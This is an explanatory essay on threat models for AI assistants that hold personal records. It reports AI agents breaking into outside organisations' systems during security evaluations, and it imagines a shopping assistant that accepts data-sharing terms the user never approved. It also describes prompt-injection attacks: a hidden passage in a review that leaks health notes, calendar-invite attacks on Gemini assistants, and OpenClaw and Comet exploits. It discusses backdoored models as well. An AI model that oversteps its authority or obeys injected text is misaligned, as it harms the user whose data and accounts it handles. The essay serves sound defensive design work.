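# Threat model for a personal-data assistant: which adversaries to assume and which to leave out

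## What does a personal-data assistant hold, and what needs protecting?

A personal-data assistant is an AI system that answers, advises or acts for one person and has standing access to that person's private records, such as mail, calendar, purchases, health notes and files. The person grants access once, and the assistant then uses it whenever a task requires it, whereas someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot decides each time what to share. The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software fetches the records, opens web pages and calls outside services, and the model's output determines which of these happens next.

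Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that "normal people" outside the software industry began at the start of 2026 to let AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) manage their calendars, read and write their files and control their browsers. The reporter's agents fill out expense reports, triage email and make hair appointments. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as commercial examples.

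An ordinary app requests one kind of data in one context. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* gives the examples of the messaging app Signal, which requests access to contacts, and a navigation app, which requests location. An assistant becomes more useful with each data source it can access, so its makers have a reason to request them all. Combined records also reveal things that no single record does. A streaming service's records show that someone is playing a list of sad songs, but an assistant that can also read their text messages can guess why.

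### What people connect

Published figures on what consumers let AI agents access are hard to reconcile. The most detailed come from *The State of Consumer AI*, a venture-capital firm's 2026 survey report, as quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The survey found that consumers had given agents access to email (36%), web browsers (33%), messaging apps (31%), cloud storage (29%), calendars (27%), health apps (23%) and financial accounts (20%).

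TechRadar does not say whom these are percentages of, and that matters a great deal. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports from a survey of 7,675 people that only 8% of US adults use agentic AI at all. Both sets of figures can be right only if the 36% is a share of agent users, or if the venture firm counted something much looser as an agent. Suppose it is a share of agent users. Then about 3% of US adults have connected their mail to an agent and just under 2% a health app. (This multiplies two surveys that may define "agent" differently, so only the order of magnitude is worth anything.)

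Menlo Ventures also has a stake in the subject. The page for its business survey, *2026* (2026), carries a banner congratulating Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on its stock-market listing, signed "your partners". The firm's polling looks respectable, at least judging by the year before, when *2025* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative sample of 5,031 US adults.

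Chatbots with no such access are far more common. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week. Marketplace's *Is AI solving the right problems for consumers?* (2026) reports that the vast majority of consumers use free versions, to search the web. The Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans had avoided AI chatbots, with privacy a leading reason (National Law Review, *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity*).

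PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt* reports that consumers increasingly link their assistants to bank and card accounts, but that the share interested in letting AI manage their money directly fell from 20% in autumn 2025 to 16% in the third quarter of 2026. People seem more willing to let an assistant read their financial data and advise them than to let it make decisions. A design that guards only against unauthorised payments would therefore leave most of what these people use the assistant for unprotected.

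### The example: a blood-pressure monitor

A woman has a clinic appointment on the 20th, and the clinic has asked her by mail to bring a week of blood-pressure readings from home. She tells her assistant to choose a monitor and order it in time.

To do this well, the assistant needs the clinic's mail (for the deadline), the calendar (she is away on the 9th and 10th, so nobody can take in a parcel), a health note with her upper-arm circumference (36 cm, too large for a standard cuff), and her address and card. It also needs outside information about which monitors are accurate, who sells them and how fast they deliver. Ordering a monitor combines shopping and health, both ordinary uses of AI. PYMNTS's *The New AI Handshake* reports that among people who used AI for at least one personal task in March 2026, 29.6% used it to find product links and 27.4% to look up symptoms or conditions.

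### The terms of a threat model

A threat model specifies the assets a designer means to protect, the adversaries to protect them from, the powers those adversaries have, and the assumptions the designer makes. An adversary is anyone who might work against the user's interest through the system, legally or not. Adversaries are in scope if the designer promises that the system will withstand them, and out of scope otherwise. Those out of scope may still be harmful or common.

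Adversaries are relevant only where somebody has something at stake. Hed Kovetz, a security specialist interviewed by CBS News, fears that others could exploit personal agents and that agents could exceed their users' instructions. An agent that oversteps without anyone's help has a reliability fault, which is outside the scope of a threat model, though some of the same limits on what the agent can do will contain the damage in either case.

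A trust boundary is a place in the system where data passes between parties that do not trust each other equally. There is one between the shop's computer and the woman's laptop. At each boundary, the designer has to ask whether the other side needs the data going out and whether anything on this side should act on the data coming in.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security promise to hold. "Trusted" here means that the promise depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. The base differs from promise to promise. For "the health notes never leave this laptop without the user's consent", it includes the processor, the operating system and the assistant's own program, since a fault in any of them could break the promise. If the model runs on a company's servers, the designer must replace that promise with a weaker one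 ("only the company sees the notes, and it keeps no copy"), which adds the company's machines and staff to the base.

If only the model's own output keeps a health note out of a web form, the model is part of the base. The promise is then only as good as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Prompt injection is text the assistant reads that the model treats as an instruction, though it does not come from the user.

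We can describe an adversary by what they can read, what they can write, what they control, and what they want. Here, writing means putting text or data where the assistant will take it in, and controlling means running the account, code or machine that handles the data. Two adversaries from the example differ widely on these four points.

| | Writer of a fake review | Company that runs the model in the cloud |
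|---|---|---|
| Can read | Public pages | Every record that the assistant sends with the request |
| Can write | A few paragraphs on a page the assistant may open | The model's answer |
| Controls | Some customer accounts at a shop | The servers and the software on them |
| Wants | Sales of one monitor | To run a paid service, and possibly to learn from the data |

It is easy to overlook what an adversary wants, and doing so wastes effort. The reviewer in the table has no use for the woman's health notes, so encrypting them more strongly does nothing against him.

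### Records, actions and advice

Three assets need protection in a personal-data assistant. Confidentiality of the records means that nobody gets to see them except the people and services that the user has accepted for the task at hand. Integrity of actions means that the assistant does what the user asked for or approved and nothing else: one monitor, with the large cuff, at the stated price, to her own address. The remaining asset is advice that serves the user. (Textbooks usually list availability next to confidentiality and integrity. An assistant that is down for an evening costs this user very little, so availability gets no further attention here.)

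An assistant can fail to keep data private even when it acts correctly, and the reverse is also possible. For example, it might place the correct order but leak the user's diagnosis by including it in the delivery notes. It might also order too many monitors without revealing any private data.

The assistant can give bad advice even when it keeps the woman's records private and takes only the actions she approves. Suppose a blood-pressure monitor reads well below the true pressure, and its seller has bought four hundred glowing reviews. The assistant reads the reviews and recommends the monitor. The woman finds the recommendation sensible and agrees, so the assistant orders it, giving the shop only the name, address and payment details it needs. Because the monitor is inaccurate, she takes a week of wrong readings to the clinic.

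Asking her to confirm the order does not help, because she relies on the same advice when she confirms it. A log of the assistant's actions would also look normal. Bad advice is harder to establish than a leak. Somebody can check whether a health note reached the shop, but showing that a recommendation was biased requires knowing what the assistant would have recommended without the planted material, and nobody can observe that. There is also no sharp line between a planted review and energetic but honest marketing.

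Still, vagueness is a poor reason for a designer to drop this asset. PYMNTS's *The AI Power User Gets Pickier* counts product research among the most durable uses of AI. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of language-model users said they had felt manipulated. This is weak evidence, because the feeling does not establish whether anyone manipulated them, or who did, but it does suggest that users care about this asset.

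### What local-first promises

Many designers who want to protect private records begin by moving them off the company's servers. One careful version of this approach is called local-first. *Local-First Software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with cloud apps, in which the server holds the authoritative copy of the data, the user's device holds a temporary duplicate, and a change counts only once it reaches the server. Local-first software keeps the primary copy on the user's laptop, tablet or phone, and uses secondary copies on servers to help keep several devices in sync.

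Seven properties follow from this, which Kleppmann and colleagues call "ideals to strive for" rather than guarantees. The software should respond without waiting for a server, make the user's work available on all her devices, remain usable offline, and let several people edit together. The data should outlive the company that made the software. Security and privacy should come by default. The user should keep ultimate ownership and control, so that no provider can lock her out.

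Only one of the 2019 paper's seven ideals is about confidentiality. A central database that holds everyone's data attracts attackers, and a rogue employee or an intruder on the company's servers can read and alter all of it. A local device holds only one person's data. Where servers do keep copies, the software *can* use end-to-end encryption so that only the user's devices can decrypt them. The adversary here is therefore anyone who gains access to the servers. None of the ideals covers the integrity of an agent's actions in the outside world or the quality of its advice, which is reasonable for a 2019 paper about documents and notes that people edit themselves.

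Kleppmann and colleagues include notes, calendars and to-do lists but explicitly exclude banking and e-commerce, which they think centralised systems serve well. Their definition therefore covers the woman's calendar and health notes but not her purchase of the monitor. End-to-end encryption protects a copy that a server only stores, but it does not necessarily protect the health note from a server that has to compute an answer from it.

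Local storage can also fail to protect data on the device itself. Microsoft's Recall, announced in May 2024, took snapshots of a PC's screen every few seconds so that users could find things they had seen before, and it stored the snapshots on the device. According to Privacy International, security analyst Kevin Beaumont found that the first version's database recorded everything the user had viewed and kept messages even after the user had deleted them from the mail or messaging app. Microsoft then made Recall opt-in and encrypted the database. When Beaumont tested it again in April 2025, he confirmed the improvements but found that one could still reach the database without administrator rights and that the filter for sensitive data did not work reliably. Every local-first design also assumes that the owner controls the device, which is no longer true if the device is rooted, meaning that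 someone has gained the operating system's highest privileges.

### Where the data goes

Suppose the woman's assistant keeps its records local-first. The order then runs as follows.

1. The assistant's program searches the local store and pulls out the clinic's mail, the calendar entries and the note on her arm. Nothing leaves the device. But the clinic wrote that mail, and strangers wrote much of the rest of the mailbox. All of it crossed a trust boundary on the day it arrived. The store is private, which does not make everything in it trustworthy.

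2. The program hands the request and the extracts to the model. If the model runs on the laptop, they cross no boundary. If it runs in the cloud, they cross a large one, and the provider's machines receive the appointment, the arm measurement and the reason for both. Privacy International gives two reasons why designers end up here: some tasks need more computing power than a personal device has, and people want the same assistant on all their devices.

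3. The assistant searches the web and opens product pages and reviews. This is a boundary with traffic both ways. The search terms go out, and "large cuff, delivery before the 13th" already tells the search service something about her. Text by sellers, reviewers and unknown others comes in, and the program passes it to the model.

4. The assistant calls the shop's tool endpoint, an outside service or plug-in that it can use directly, without a web page made for human eyes. Here too data crosses in both directions. The endpoint first supplies a description of what it does and which details it requires. The assistant sends the product, the cuff size, the address and the payment details. The shop has no need of the appointment or the diagnosis, and whether they stay behind depends on what the assistant puts into the call. Back come a price, a delivery date and a confirmation.

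5. The program files the confirmation in the local store, enters the delivery in the calendar and reports to the user. If she has several devices, a copy also crosses the boundary to the server that synchronises them, in encrypted form if the designer followed the advice of 2019. The shop's text now sits among her own records, and the model may read it again in some later task.

An on-device model removes the cloud boundary in step 2. The boundaries at the mailbox, the web and the shop remain, because the assistant has to cross them to find and buy a monitor.

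The model's input has no internal boundaries, though a designer would badly want them there. By step 4 it contains the woman's request, her health note, the clinic's mail, a dozen reviews by strangers and the shop's description of its own service. The program may label each piece with its origin, but the model receives them all as one run of text, and any part of that text can affect its next output.

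## How does one decide which adversaries to assume?

By the time the woman's assistant has ordered the monitor, a clinic, a dozen reviewers, a search service, a shop and perhaps a model provider have each written or read part of what it handled. Others could pick up her laptop, listen on the network or tamper with the model. No designer can make guarantees about all of them. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a set of rules for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) say that a threat model is meant to identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out. They argue that some threats must be ruled out because nearly every system falls to an attacker with enough dedication and resources.

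*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an adversary by position (outsider, legitimate user, or someone who can corrupt a component before delivery), knowledge of the system, goal and persistence. This is a good way to compare adversaries, but it does not determine which of them a design should withstand. That depends mostly on how easily the adversary can get access, what they gain, how much harm the user suffers, and whether the design could do anything about it.

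### The test for scope

Ease of access matters most when one attack can reach many victims. Posting a review takes minutes, and every assistant that shops for a monitor may read it, whereas stealing a laptop takes a trip to one house and yields one person's data. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a paper on assistants that run continuously, uses the term "untrusted-but-admitted" for people who have this easy access. Their content, such as emails, group chat messages and web pages, reaches the agent through a channel that the owner switched on, although she has no particular trust in them. Designers should not rely on an attacker's ignorance, either. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the agent's source code and default settings, as operating systems researchers commonly do.

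The designer asks what each adversary would gain in order to judge who would bother to attack. This is the least reliable of the four questions, because it requires guesses about motives and because small gains add up. A health note worth a few cents is still worth stealing if a single web page can collect a million of them. The designer therefore learns little from gain without weighing it against the difficulty of access. Gain alone does rule out people who have access but no use for what they learn, such as a courier who sees that a parcel came from a medical shop.

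The harm to a user can differ greatly from the adversary's gain. A seller who cheats to make one more sale earns perhaps twenty dollars, while the buyer takes a week of wrong readings to her doctor. A designer who ranked adversaries by what they stand to gain would put this seller near the bottom of the list.

The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, explains most clearly what a design could do against an adversary. It excludes anyone who has logged into the device as the user. That person can replace the browser's program files, change its settings and read whatever the user can read, so no application could offer a serious defence.

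This is a good argument, but its conclusion depends on its premises. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) lists eight adversaries of an assistant that watches a shared screen and gives a reason for including or excluding each. It excludes malware in control of the operating system because no defence exists without a trusted-computing design, which is close to Chromium's reasoning. It excludes compromised servers and storage as a "reasonable exclusion for the current prototype", a reason that no longer applies once the assistant is released. It says only that a poisoned model is a broader systems-security problem. Rescorla and Korver require authors to state which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", and of these three reasons, only the one about malware would satisfy someone who wants to rely on the product.

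The questions give conflicting answers about prompt injection. Access takes almost no effort and the harm can be severe, so the author of malicious text belongs in scope. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* says that making language models resist this kind of manipulation "seems infeasible in the foreseeable future", and by Chromium's reasoning that would put the same author out of scope. Designers can resolve the conflict by making a narrower promise. Although they cannot guarantee that no text will ever deceive the model, they may be able to promise that a deceived model cannot send the health notes to a stranger, because ordinary software outside the model controls what leaves the device. Rescorla and Korver similarly hold that protecting against a compromised computer at either end of a connection is extraordinarily difficult, but that a protocol can limit the damage.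 The limits of the design should therefore determine how much designers promise, and they justify excluding an adversary only when no worthwhile promise remains.

Designers can also exclude an adversary who can reach the same asset by an easier route that the design cannot close. Someone who can read the woman's mailbox on the mail provider's servers does not need to attack her assistant to get the clinic's letter. Designers should use this argument sparingly, since an assistant can make a tedious route easy.

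### No promise does not mean no danger

An attack about which the designer makes no promise may still be a common one.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates the likelihood of prompt injection as "High", both for instructions in a message to the agent and for instructions in content the agent fetches. The maintainers do not accept vulnerability reports about attacks that consist only of prompt injection and get past no other security boundary. They expect the attack but do not treat each new instance as a bug, presumably because they have no patch that would end it.

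They are right to expect it. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, records a demonstration in which researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer used a malicious web page to make OpenClaw's model call an unrestricted execution tool without the user noticing. A script then planted lasting instructions for later sessions. It is debatable whether this counts as injection alone, given what the model could reach. OpenClaw writes of its security programme that "Nothing is out of scope," but this refers to the parts of the software the programme covers and is not a promise about attackers.

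Rescorla and Korver ask for a distinction that would help such a user. Authors must list which attacks are out of scope, which in-scope attacks the protocol stops, and which in-scope attacks it remains susceptible to. Rescorla and Korver also want a clear description of the risk left after all the protections are in place. Designers who know that injection still works on their assistant can say so in that description, where users will see it, and need not move injection out of scope to keep the document honest.

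A decision about scope can also go out of date. Chromium used to exclude fingerprinting, which means recognizing users by the distinctive features of their browsers, from its threat model. In August 2019 the project added it as a privacy bug, while acknowledging that a full fix was a long-term goal. The discovery of Spectre, a class of attacks that exploit side effects of how processors work, also made Chromium's engineers reconsider what one web page might learn about another, as the project's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* describes.

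Arkko and Farrell (2021) raise a similar challenge to Rescorla and Korver's own guidelines, which assume that the computers at both ends of a connection are sound and that the danger lies in between. *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* proposes adding endpoints that an attacker has taken over, that are hostile from the start, or whose operators have different interests from the user's. The shop that sells the monitor belongs to the last group, even though it does nothing illegal.

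### What published threat models assume

Researchers who build protections for assistants assume very different adversaries. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu et al., 2026) masks private content in phone screenshots before a remote model receives them. It treats that model as honest-but-curious, meaning it follows the agreed protocol but may keep, inspect or reuse whatever it receives. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) applies the same label to the agent in the user's browser, which may collect too much or leak data to its own developers with no attacker involved. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) treats the tools the agent calls as untrusted.

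Two other papers study attacks rather than privacy filters. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) tests OpenClaw against hostile content and services. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) analyses skills, which are packages that users install to give an agent new abilities.

| Work and system | Adversaries in scope | Trusted or out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues: phone agent with a remote model | Curious remote model; exposure through transmitted screenshots and logs | Trusted: phone and local software. Out: compromised operating system, malicious apps, active network attacks, compromised model, prompt injection |
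| Zhang and colleagues: web agent | The agent itself, as curious or careless | Trusted: user's machine and browser. Out: compromised operating system, malicious extensions, network attacks |
| Wu and colleagues: assistant with memory and tools | Dishonest, malicious or compromised tools; a model that makes mistakes | Trusted: the software around the model. Assumed absent: malice in the model |
| Negi and Beshane: screen-sharing assistant | Malicious screen content; private content that appears briefly; in part, meeting participants and leaks in the assistant's answers | Out: compromised servers, poisoned model or supply chain, compromised operating system |
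| Wang and colleagues: OpenClaw | Anyone who can send input or control content or services that the agent uses | Out: compromised operating system, altered model or agent code, physical attacks |
| Li et al.: agent skills | Attackers who work through the format, distribution or loading of skills | Out: attacks on the model, flaws in the operating system, compromise of the model provider |
| *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*: always-on assistant | Anyone whose content the owner has admitted | Assumed absent: physical access, full control of the host, collusion with the model provider |

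Almost all of the threat models exclude whoever controls the operating system, and Chromium's argument supports this exclusion. They differ on prompt injection. Shen and colleagues leave it out, whereas Negi and Beshane call malicious screen content their primary concern.

Combining several of these protections may not preserve all their guarantees, because one protection can depend on the absence of an adversary that another team expects. For example, the guarantee for screenshot masking holds only if nobody manipulates the agent, but Wu and colleagues expect malicious tools to attempt this.

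An attack study's findings also depend on how it defines success. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if private data leaks, the agent takes a forbidden action, or harm occurs after the attacker has stopped sending anything. Under this definition, bought reviews that lead an agent to order an inaccurate monitor would not count as a successful attack.

### Adversaries in combination

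If the designer of the woman's assistant considers the reviewer and the shop separately, each looks tolerable. The reviewer can write text that the assistant reads, but has no way to receive anything back. The shop receives whatever the assistant puts into an order, but an honest order contains only the product, the address and the payment details. However, the seller of the monitor could both write the review and run the shop's tool endpoint. The seller could then use the review to induce the assistant to put the health note in the order, and receive the note through the shop.

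The two parties do not have to know each other. In Shen and colleagues' design, the phone temporarily reveals a masked part of the screen when an action requires it, and logs each reveal. This is sensible because automatic masking sometimes hides something the task needs. But malicious text on the screen might lead the remote model to request parts the task does not need, and a curious provider could then keep them. The text's author gains nothing from this, and the provider breaks no rule. This possibility is an inference from the design, and Shen and colleagues did not test it. Their threat model includes the curious model but excludes injection, so it does not cover this combination of the two.

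*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, faults researchers for studying prompt injection, tool misuse and the poisoning of an agent's memory as separate attacks, although these often have the same structural cause and one can lead to another. Some studies explicitly rule out combinations. For example, *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), an evaluation of systems with several agents, gives its adversary a single account or service and excludes collusion. This is reasonable in an experiment because it lets the experimenters attribute a result to one change, but the developers of a product can't control who else is present.

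However, nobody can analyse every combination of adversaries, since the eight that Negi and Beshane list form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. The survey instead organises the analysis by boundary, such as the one between agent and tool or between the system and its environment. At the boundary with the shop, the designer asks what data could leave if everything the model has read were hostile, and then limits it. The answer does not depend on how many people wrote the hostile text or whether they cooperated.

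### The network eavesdropper

Rescorla and Korver assume an attacker with nearly complete control of the channel, who can read every packet, remove or change packets unnoticed, and forge packets that seem to come from a trusted machine. The assumption is justified because anyone in range can receive a wireless signal. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019), which covers Google's phone system, lists fake Wi-Fi access points as threats, along with public Wi-Fi portals that break encrypted connections. These threats are relevant here because the woman may well order her monitor from a café.

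The argument for leaving the eavesdropper out of an assistant's threat model is that encryption between device and server is already the standard remedy. It hides the content and lets the device verify the server's identity, so the assistant's makers have little to add.

Rescorla and Korver require anyone who relies on a lower layer for security to specify what protection they expect from it. For the assistant, this means checking every connection, including the smallest tool endpoint and the link between the user's laptop and phone. AllArkive, a small project that runs a local AI over offline reference works, keeps all its services on one machine by default. Its *Threat model* warns that once a user opts in to access over a network, the network's operator can see the traffic to the machine.

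A threat model that leaves out eavesdroppers fails as soon as one connection lacks proper encryption. Designers should assume that someone will try to read the content of the traffic, since protecting it takes little effort. The pattern of the traffic is harder to protect. Encryption does not normally hide that a user's laptop contacted a clinic and then a medical supplier, so a designer who cannot conceal this should state it as a remaining risk.

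### The state that wants one person's records

An intelligence service that pursues one individual can use expensive methods, such as unpublished flaws in an operating system, seizure of the hardware and legal orders. It can also get data more easily from the clinic or the mail provider than from the assistant. AllArkive's developers say they cannot help against a targeted attacker who can run code on the machine, or after someone has taken and decrypted it. Most designers of consumer products should say the same.

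There are still reasons to include states as adversaries. An assistant gathers in one place data that an investigator would otherwise have to collect from a dozen companies, and a journalist or dissident whose data is exposed may go to prison. A state also doesn't need an expensive attack if an ordinary email can steer the assistant.

Designers should therefore exclude specific capabilities rather than specific attackers. For example, it is defensible to make no promise against unpublished flaws in the operating system. Excluding governments would be too broad, because a government could also send a malicious email, which the design has to withstand whoever sends it.

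Excluding physical attacks is harder to justify for servers than for the laptop. Rescorla and Korver observe that protocol designers generally ignore such attacks, except where compromising one system would compromise everyone who depends on it. A server that processes millions of people's records is such a system. An attack too expensive to be worth one woman's health notes may be worth the money when it exposes all those records. A company that advertises its assistant to people at risk of persecution can no longer exclude physical attacks either, even if its documents still do.

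### The partner who knows the passcode

*The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* lists unlocked, shared devices in the hands of another authorised user as a threat and gives intimate partner abuse as an example. This adversary belongs near the top by the first three questions of the test, because the partner already has access, the motive can be strong, and the harm can include violence.

Chromium, by contrast, argues that whoever has logged in as the user can read the mail directly, and that every application has to trust the person at the keyboard. The project recommends using the screen lock and giving each person a separate account. That is good advice for flatmates, but it doesn't help someone whose partner insists on knowing her passcode.

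The argument for excluding someone who has the unlocked device is weaker for an assistant than for a browser. Someone with ten minutes and an unlocked phone could always scroll through the owner's mail, but would probably miss most of what mattered. With an assistant, the same person can ask whom the owner met last month and what she told the clinic, and get an answer drawn from every record at once. This adversary can't be excluded on the grounds that there is an easier route to the data, because the assistant is now the easier route.

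Many threat models count users as possible attackers. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), for instance, includes users who try to use an agent for purposes its operator never authorised. That assumption suits a company's chatbot. The designer of a personal-data assistant normally has no reason to suspect its owner, and so may drop the user from the list of adversaries. This leaves the assistant open to a partner who uses it under the owner's name.

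Designers can require a separate secret before the assistant opens health notes, and keep a record of past questions that the owner can inspect. These measures are limited, because a coercive partner may demand that secret too, and may delete the record. Designers could realistically promise that a person holding the unlocked device gets no more from the assistant than from the apps themselves. The threat model can't leave this adversary out once the assistant combines or retains more than the apps display, as the first version of Microsoft's Recall did when it kept messages after users had deleted them.

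### The model with a planted backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker intended. Negi and Beshane, Li et al., and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* all leave tampering with the model out of scope. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the model's training or distribution, which is far harder to get than the ability to post a review. An assistant's developer who buys or downloads a finished model is also unlikely to find a carefully hidden trigger.

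But one successful attack would reach every user of the model at once. It would also combine well with attacks that take little effort, since anyone who knows the trigger could put it in an email or on a product page.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) takes this threat as its subject and recommends controls that do not require finding the backdoor. No single run of the agent should combine unrestricted reading of memory and files with unrestricted sending to the outside. The agent should be unable to change its own core policy. Operators should attest the whole deployed system, so that they can establish which software and which model are running, and should treat any change as a new release to examine. (Attestation identifies the model file. It cannot establish that the file was clean to begin with.)

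These recommendations are for sensitive scientific, governmental and industrial systems, and the paper acknowledges that they have drawbacks. Human review of everything that leaves the system would defeat the purpose of an assistant that is supposed to buy things. The limit on combining reading and sending also suits such an assistant, though, and designers need it against prompt injection anyway.

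A designer can therefore reasonably promise to limit what a backdoor could do without promising to detect it. Ignoring backdoors entirely is indefensible when the assistant installs models from unchecked sources, or when nothing but the model's own refusal prevents it from sending the health notes over the network.

### The model that exceeds its instructions

Wu and colleagues assume that the model is "not malicious but error-prone". For example, a travel tool might make a vague request for relevant user data, and the model might share more than the tool needs. This assumption is common and has practical merits. An adversary without a motive is hard to model, and a designer who treated every step as potentially malicious would have to ask the user to approve each one. Wu and colleagues warn that constant permission requests defeat the purpose of automation.

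Disclosures in 2026 cast doubt on the assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during security evaluations. The incidents suggest that "error" is the wrong word for this behaviour. An error is usually an isolated slip, which a confirmation screen or a second attempt will probably catch. An agent that pursues its task past the limits of its authority may try another way when the first is blocked, and a barrier that stops nearly all random slips can fail against repeated, purposeful attempts. The agents were working on hacking exercises, so the incidents provide very little evidence of how often a shopping assistant would overstep, and they don't establish that the agents were hostile to anyone.

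For a mild example, suppose the woman has said the monitor must arrive before the 13th, and her usual shop has sold out. The assistant opens an account in her name at another shop and accepts terms that let the shop share health-related purchases with advertisers. It has put her deadline ahead of limits she never thought to state, though it has misread nothing and isn't trying to harm her.

Strictly speaking, this is a reliability fault. But designers can limit the model's powers without settling its motives. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* treats the model as "a completely untrusted component". It compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a fraudulent email. The operating system should stay secure whatever that user does. Wu and colleagues make a milder assumption, but they partly follow this approach in practice by placing their permission software outside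 the model's direct reach.

For records and actions, the designer should treat everything the model might output as in scope, whatever the cause, and need not decide whether the model is hostile. Assuming that the model only makes mistakes is not enough when its own compliance is the only thing preventing it from misusing the payment card or the network. To offer any advice, however, the designer has to assume that the model is not working against the woman, because she is using it for its judgement. Outside software can refuse an order above a set price, but it cannot easily tell whether the recommended monitor was the best choice for a 36 cm arm.

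## What can malicious content do to an assistant that reads it?

An attacker who plants malicious content has the least access of any adversary in this threat model. They can only put text where the assistant will read it, such as in a web page, an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document or a product review. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who posts comments or buys advertisements and sees neither the agent's queries nor its responses. This attacker learns about the woman with the clinic appointment only if her own assistant sends them the information.

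Attackers' motives vary more than their methods. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) lists a boss or spouse who wants to know where somebody is, a burglar who wants a window open, a marketer, a detective and an obsessive fan. They need the victim's email address but no expertise in machine learning, and an attacker who puts the malicious content in a review doesn't need the address.

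These attackers cannot observe their victim, but they can test their attacks in advance. Anyone can sign up for the same assistant, fill it with invented records and try different texts until one works. They can then use only that text against the victim's assistant.

### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes what should come next. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for an agent that browses the web. At step $t$, the model's input is the history $h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t\}$, where $x$ is the user's task, each $o$ is something the agent has observed, such as a web page, and each $a$ is an action it has taken. The agent's next action is a function of that whole history.

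Developers train models to follow instructions in ordinary language, which makes the models useful. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) notes that models will follow any instruction that reaches them, whoever wrote it. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack in which a website runs a visitor's typed text as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but a language model receives instructions and other text through the same input.

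Developers can mark where outside text begins and ends, and train the model to distrust the text between the marks. This helps, but the marks are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. The security firm Trail of Bits tested the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its report, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, says that the assistant often acted on passages that falsely claimed to come from the system or the user.

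Even perfect marks would leave a problem, because an assistant should act on some instructions in outside text. The clinic's mail is data, but it contains an instruction to bring a week of readings, and the woman wants her assistant to act on it. An assistant that ignored every instruction in outside text would miss the deadline. The model therefore has to judge which outside instructions serve the user's request, and attackers can write text to influence that judgement. Shapira and colleagues did this by presenting their injections as help with the task instead of as orders to abandon it. They report success rates of 80% to 100% against four web agents from 2025, including OpenAI's Operator.

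### From a review to a leak

Suppose someone posts a review of a popular blood-pressure monitor. Most of it is ordinary praise, but in one passage the reviewer tells AI assistants that sending the buyer's medical details to an outside page is part of choosing the right cuff.

The woman asks for a monitor. After the assistant's program opens the product page, the model's input contains both her health note and the hostile passage.

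If the model treats the passage as irrelevant, nothing happens. If it takes the passage as a step in the task, it directs the program to open the outside page and include the arm measurement, the appointment and the reason for it. The program does this because opening pages is one of its functions, and the reviewer finds the details in their server logs. The assistant then returns to the shop and orders the right monitor, with the large cuff, for delivery before the 13th.

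The reviewer could carry out this attack without knowing that the woman existed, by writing the passage to request whatever data the assistant held. Her monitor arrives on time, so she has no reason to suspect a leak, and only a log of outgoing requests would reveal it.

### Attacks on real products

Nassi and colleagues attacked three assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the phone app and Google Assistant. They sent their own accounts a calendar invitation with a prompt injection in its title. Whether a stranger's invitation appears in a calendar automatically depends on the user's settings. When the user asked about the week's events, the assistant fetched the titles, and the injection entered the model's input. In several demonstrations, nothing visible happened until the user thanked the assistant.

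The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios using invitations, emails and shared documents. The assistants deleted appointments, switched on a boiler, opened windows, streamed video of the user through Zoom and sent out private data through the phone's browser. Google had separated the agents for the calendar, the home and other services so that only a central model could call them. But the central model read whatever the calendar agent returned, including the title of the invitation, and could then call the home agent.

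Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They adapted a scoring scheme from the car industry, which combines the worst damage an attack could do with the average of six scores for how easy it is to carry out. Most of the attacks average 2.5 out of 3, just above the scheme's 2.4 threshold for "very likely". A slightly stricter scorer would have rated them only "likely", but under the scheme's matrix they would all still be high to critical risk, so the 73% would not change. That figure is not a success rate, because none of the six scores measures how often the model follows malicious instructions.

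Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that looks for injections. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical", but the researchers filmed the attacks on a live product.

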